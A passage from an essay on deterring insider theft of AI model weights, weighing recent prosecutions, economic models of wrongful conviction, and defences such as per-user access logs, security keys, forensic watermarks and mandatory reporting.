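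Ding also had a one-way ticket for the day after FBI agents searched his house. An employee with a home in another country may leave within days of learning about an investigation. A 90 per cent chance of custody is therefore a reasonable estimate only if the laboratory calls the police quickly and the suspect doesn't find out first.

The charge is also much less serious than the early publicity suggested. A grand jury indicted Alfozan on 27 October for intercepting oral communications, not for trade-secret theft or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). If convicted, he could face up to five years in prison, three years of supervision afterwards and a fine of up to $250,000, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Earlier in November,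 Vince Chhabria, the judge who sentenced Ding, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody if the government had no evidence for a graver charge.

Prosecutors then told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. At a hearing on 24 November they said they had found trade-secret material on his computer. Tse ordered his release that day on a $1 million bond. The judge said there was "no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan must wear a GPS ankle monitor, keep to a curfew and stay in northern California. The court has scheduled his trial for 20 January 2027, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

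Courts can punish a suspect only for what prosecutors can prove, and secret recording is easier to prove than an intention to help a foreign government. Raising the 15-year maximum for economic espionage would not affect Alfozan unless prosecutors found more evidence.

### Accusing the wrong person

Closer monitoring and quicker arrests will also lead to accusations against people who did nothing. These are unjust, and they may weaken deterrence as well. The economist Ivan Png analysed such mistakes in *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (1986). Let p_g be the chance that a guilty person is punished, p_i the chance that an innocent person is, and S the size of the punishment. Someone who cares only about averages steals if his gain, G, is larger than the punishment that stealing adds:

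G > (p_g − p_i) × S

*Better that X guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer*, a later paper on the same models, explains the reasoning through the relative benefit of staying honest. An employee who may go to prison even if he stays honest has less to lose by stealing.

Suppose a court punishes 30 per cent of thieves and 1 per cent of honest employees, each with a ten-year sentence. Stealing adds 2.9 years to an employee's expected sentence. A more aggressive campaign raises the figures to 35 and 10 per cent. It punishes a larger share of thieves, but stealing now adds only 2.5 years, so the campaign deters theft less than the earlier policy did.

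In this formula, one more percentage point of wrongful convictions weakens deterrence exactly as much as one fewer point of correct ones. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, argue that the two effects are equal only for people who are indifferent to risk. For cautious people, wrongful convictions weaken deterrence more. Suppose an engineer's satisfaction is the square root of his wealth in millions of dollars. He has $4 million, could steal another $5 million, and would lose $3 million if convicted. A wrongful conviction takes him from $4 million to $1 million and lowers his satisfaction by 1 unit. If he steals, keeps the money and is convicted, he goes from $9 million to $6 million and loses only 0.55 units, because he has more money to fall back on.

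In two experiments by Rizzolli and Stanca, participants could steal from one another and faced different chances of wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal. Both errors increased stealing, and wrongful convictions increased it more. Participants risked nothing comparable to prison or the loss of a career, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

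Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objected that the usual argument that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence confuses two kinds of mistake. A court may be wrong about the act, for example by treating a permitted transfer as theft. This risk does reduce the advantage of honesty, and an honest engineer can avoid it only by avoiding the work. A court may also be wrong about identity and blame an engineer for somebody else's theft. That could happen whether or not he has stolen something himself, so it lowers the payoffs from honesty and theft alike.

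Lando's distinction is sound, but mistakes about identity can still weaken deterrence by making the thief less likely to be punished. If five engineers share an account and investigators pick one of them at random, a thief among the five has only a 20 per cent chance of being blamed. Once a court has convicted the wrong person, the police also stop looking for the thief.

Wrongful convictions are probably too rare at AI laboratories for Png's effect to matter much. If one honest employee in 1,000 were wrongly imprisoned, the deterrent effect of a ten-year sentence would shrink by the equivalent of less than four days in prison. Wrongful accusations are a bigger danger, because an engineer can lose his job as soon as his employer suspects him. Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and its software flags 90 per cent of thieves and 0.1 per cent of honest staff. It will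 flag about ten honest people, so anyone it flags has only an 8 per cent chance of being the thief, and suspending everyone flagged would mostly punish innocent people.

Prosecutors abandoned some cases brought under the Justice Department's China Initiative. In July 2021 they dropped charges against several visiting Chinese researchers whom they had accused of hiding military ties. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was arrested in January 2021 over alleged failures to disclose links with China in grant applications. Prosecutors dropped his case a year later because they could no longer prove it. Most of these cases concerned disclosure rather than theft, and a dropped charge does not prove that the accusation was false.

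An earlier case is closer to trade-secret theft. In 2015 the government accused Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia, of sending China the design of a device called a pocket heater. It dropped the charges after experts explained that his drawings showed something else. The government was wrong about what Xi had done, and a specialist could have caught the mistake before the arrest.

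Such cases can also reduce the chance of noticing a real theft. Google caught Ding only after a tip from outside. Chinese-born engineers are well placed to hear of start-ups like his, and they will be less willing to talk to the FBI if they think it treats them as suspects. Nobody seems to have measured how many tips are lost this way.

### Measures for each step

The cheapest way to identify more of the employees who steal weights is to give everyone with access to the weights a separate account and log each use. If five people share an account, giving each their own may raise the chance of identifying the thief from 20 per cent to nearly 100. A separate team should keep the logs, so that the engineers who use the weights can't delete them. The laboratory should also keep the logs for years, because a stolen copy may surface long after the transfer. It has to tell its staff about the logs,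 though not how the alarms work.

Logs are weaker against an outsider with a stolen password, because they record the name of the employee it belongs to. Requiring a physical security key as well as the password helps, since a hacker in another country can't copy the key. This also protects the employee from suspicion.

A forensic watermark, a hidden pattern of very small changes to the weights, can help trace a stolen copy when it turns up. A laboratory can give each copy a different pattern. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model, recording the time and the server or data centre the copy came from. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one processor. They could still read the message without error after training the model a little further, as a thief might before using it.

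They considered the watermark cheap, effective and the most promising of the three defences they examined. There is good evidence that it is cheap, but calling it effective is premature, because they did not test whether a thief who was looking for the mark could remove it, and a well-funded state could afford to try.

The watermark identifies a copy, not a person, so it works best together with logs. If 40 people had access to the weights during the year but only three used a particular server on the day in question, the mark reduces the number of suspects from 40 to three. Prosecutors could also use the watermark in court to prove where the files came from without revealing an intelligence source.

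However, the laboratory needs the files to read the mark. It can get them if the thief publishes them or the police seize a buyer's computers, but probably not if an intelligence agency runs the model in its own building. Watermarks should therefore deter hackers who need to sell the weights, and companies that might buy them, more than they deter states.

The four-step formula does not account for a laboratory that notices a theft, identifies the employee and dismisses him without telling the police. If laboratories report only half of the thefts they solve, the employee's chance of punishment is 14.4 per cent instead of 28.8. A law requiring them to report every theft they solve would double that chance without any new monitoring. It could also make laboratories less eager to look for thefts, since they would not have to report those they hadn't found. Making the reports confidential to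 the FBI would reduce that temptation, because investors and customers would not hear about them. The law could also require minimum standards of logging.

Prompt reporting also makes it easier to arrest suspects before they leave the country, because the FBI can ask a court for a warrant or watch an airport only after it knows there is a suspect. Laboratories should probably agree in advance whom to call and which records to hand over, so that they don't have to work this out when an engineer is about to leave.

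Investigators sometimes need more time than the law allows. In August 2026 Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would extend the period for bringing export-control cases from five years to ten, according to the news agency IANS. The senators said that Chinese smuggling operations often take longer than five years to uncover and prosecute.

The bill covers breaches of export controls, such as smuggling the chips on which a stolen model might run. It would not extend the general five-year limit on prosecuting federal crimes, which applies to trade-secret theft, though Congress could do that separately. If investigators had a 15 per cent chance each year of identifying a thief they had not yet found, they would identify 56 per cent of thieves within five years and 80 per cent within ten. Thieves would discount the later punishments, so extending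 the limit to ten years would raise expected punishment by about 35 per cent for a thief with a 5 per cent discount rate, and by about 16 per cent at a rate of 20 per cent.

A longer statute of limitations would help only with thieves whom investigators are slow to identify. Once a grand jury has indicted a suspect, prosecutors can wait for him to travel, as they did with Xu Zewei. Extending the limit from five years to ten would not help against a state operator who stays at home.
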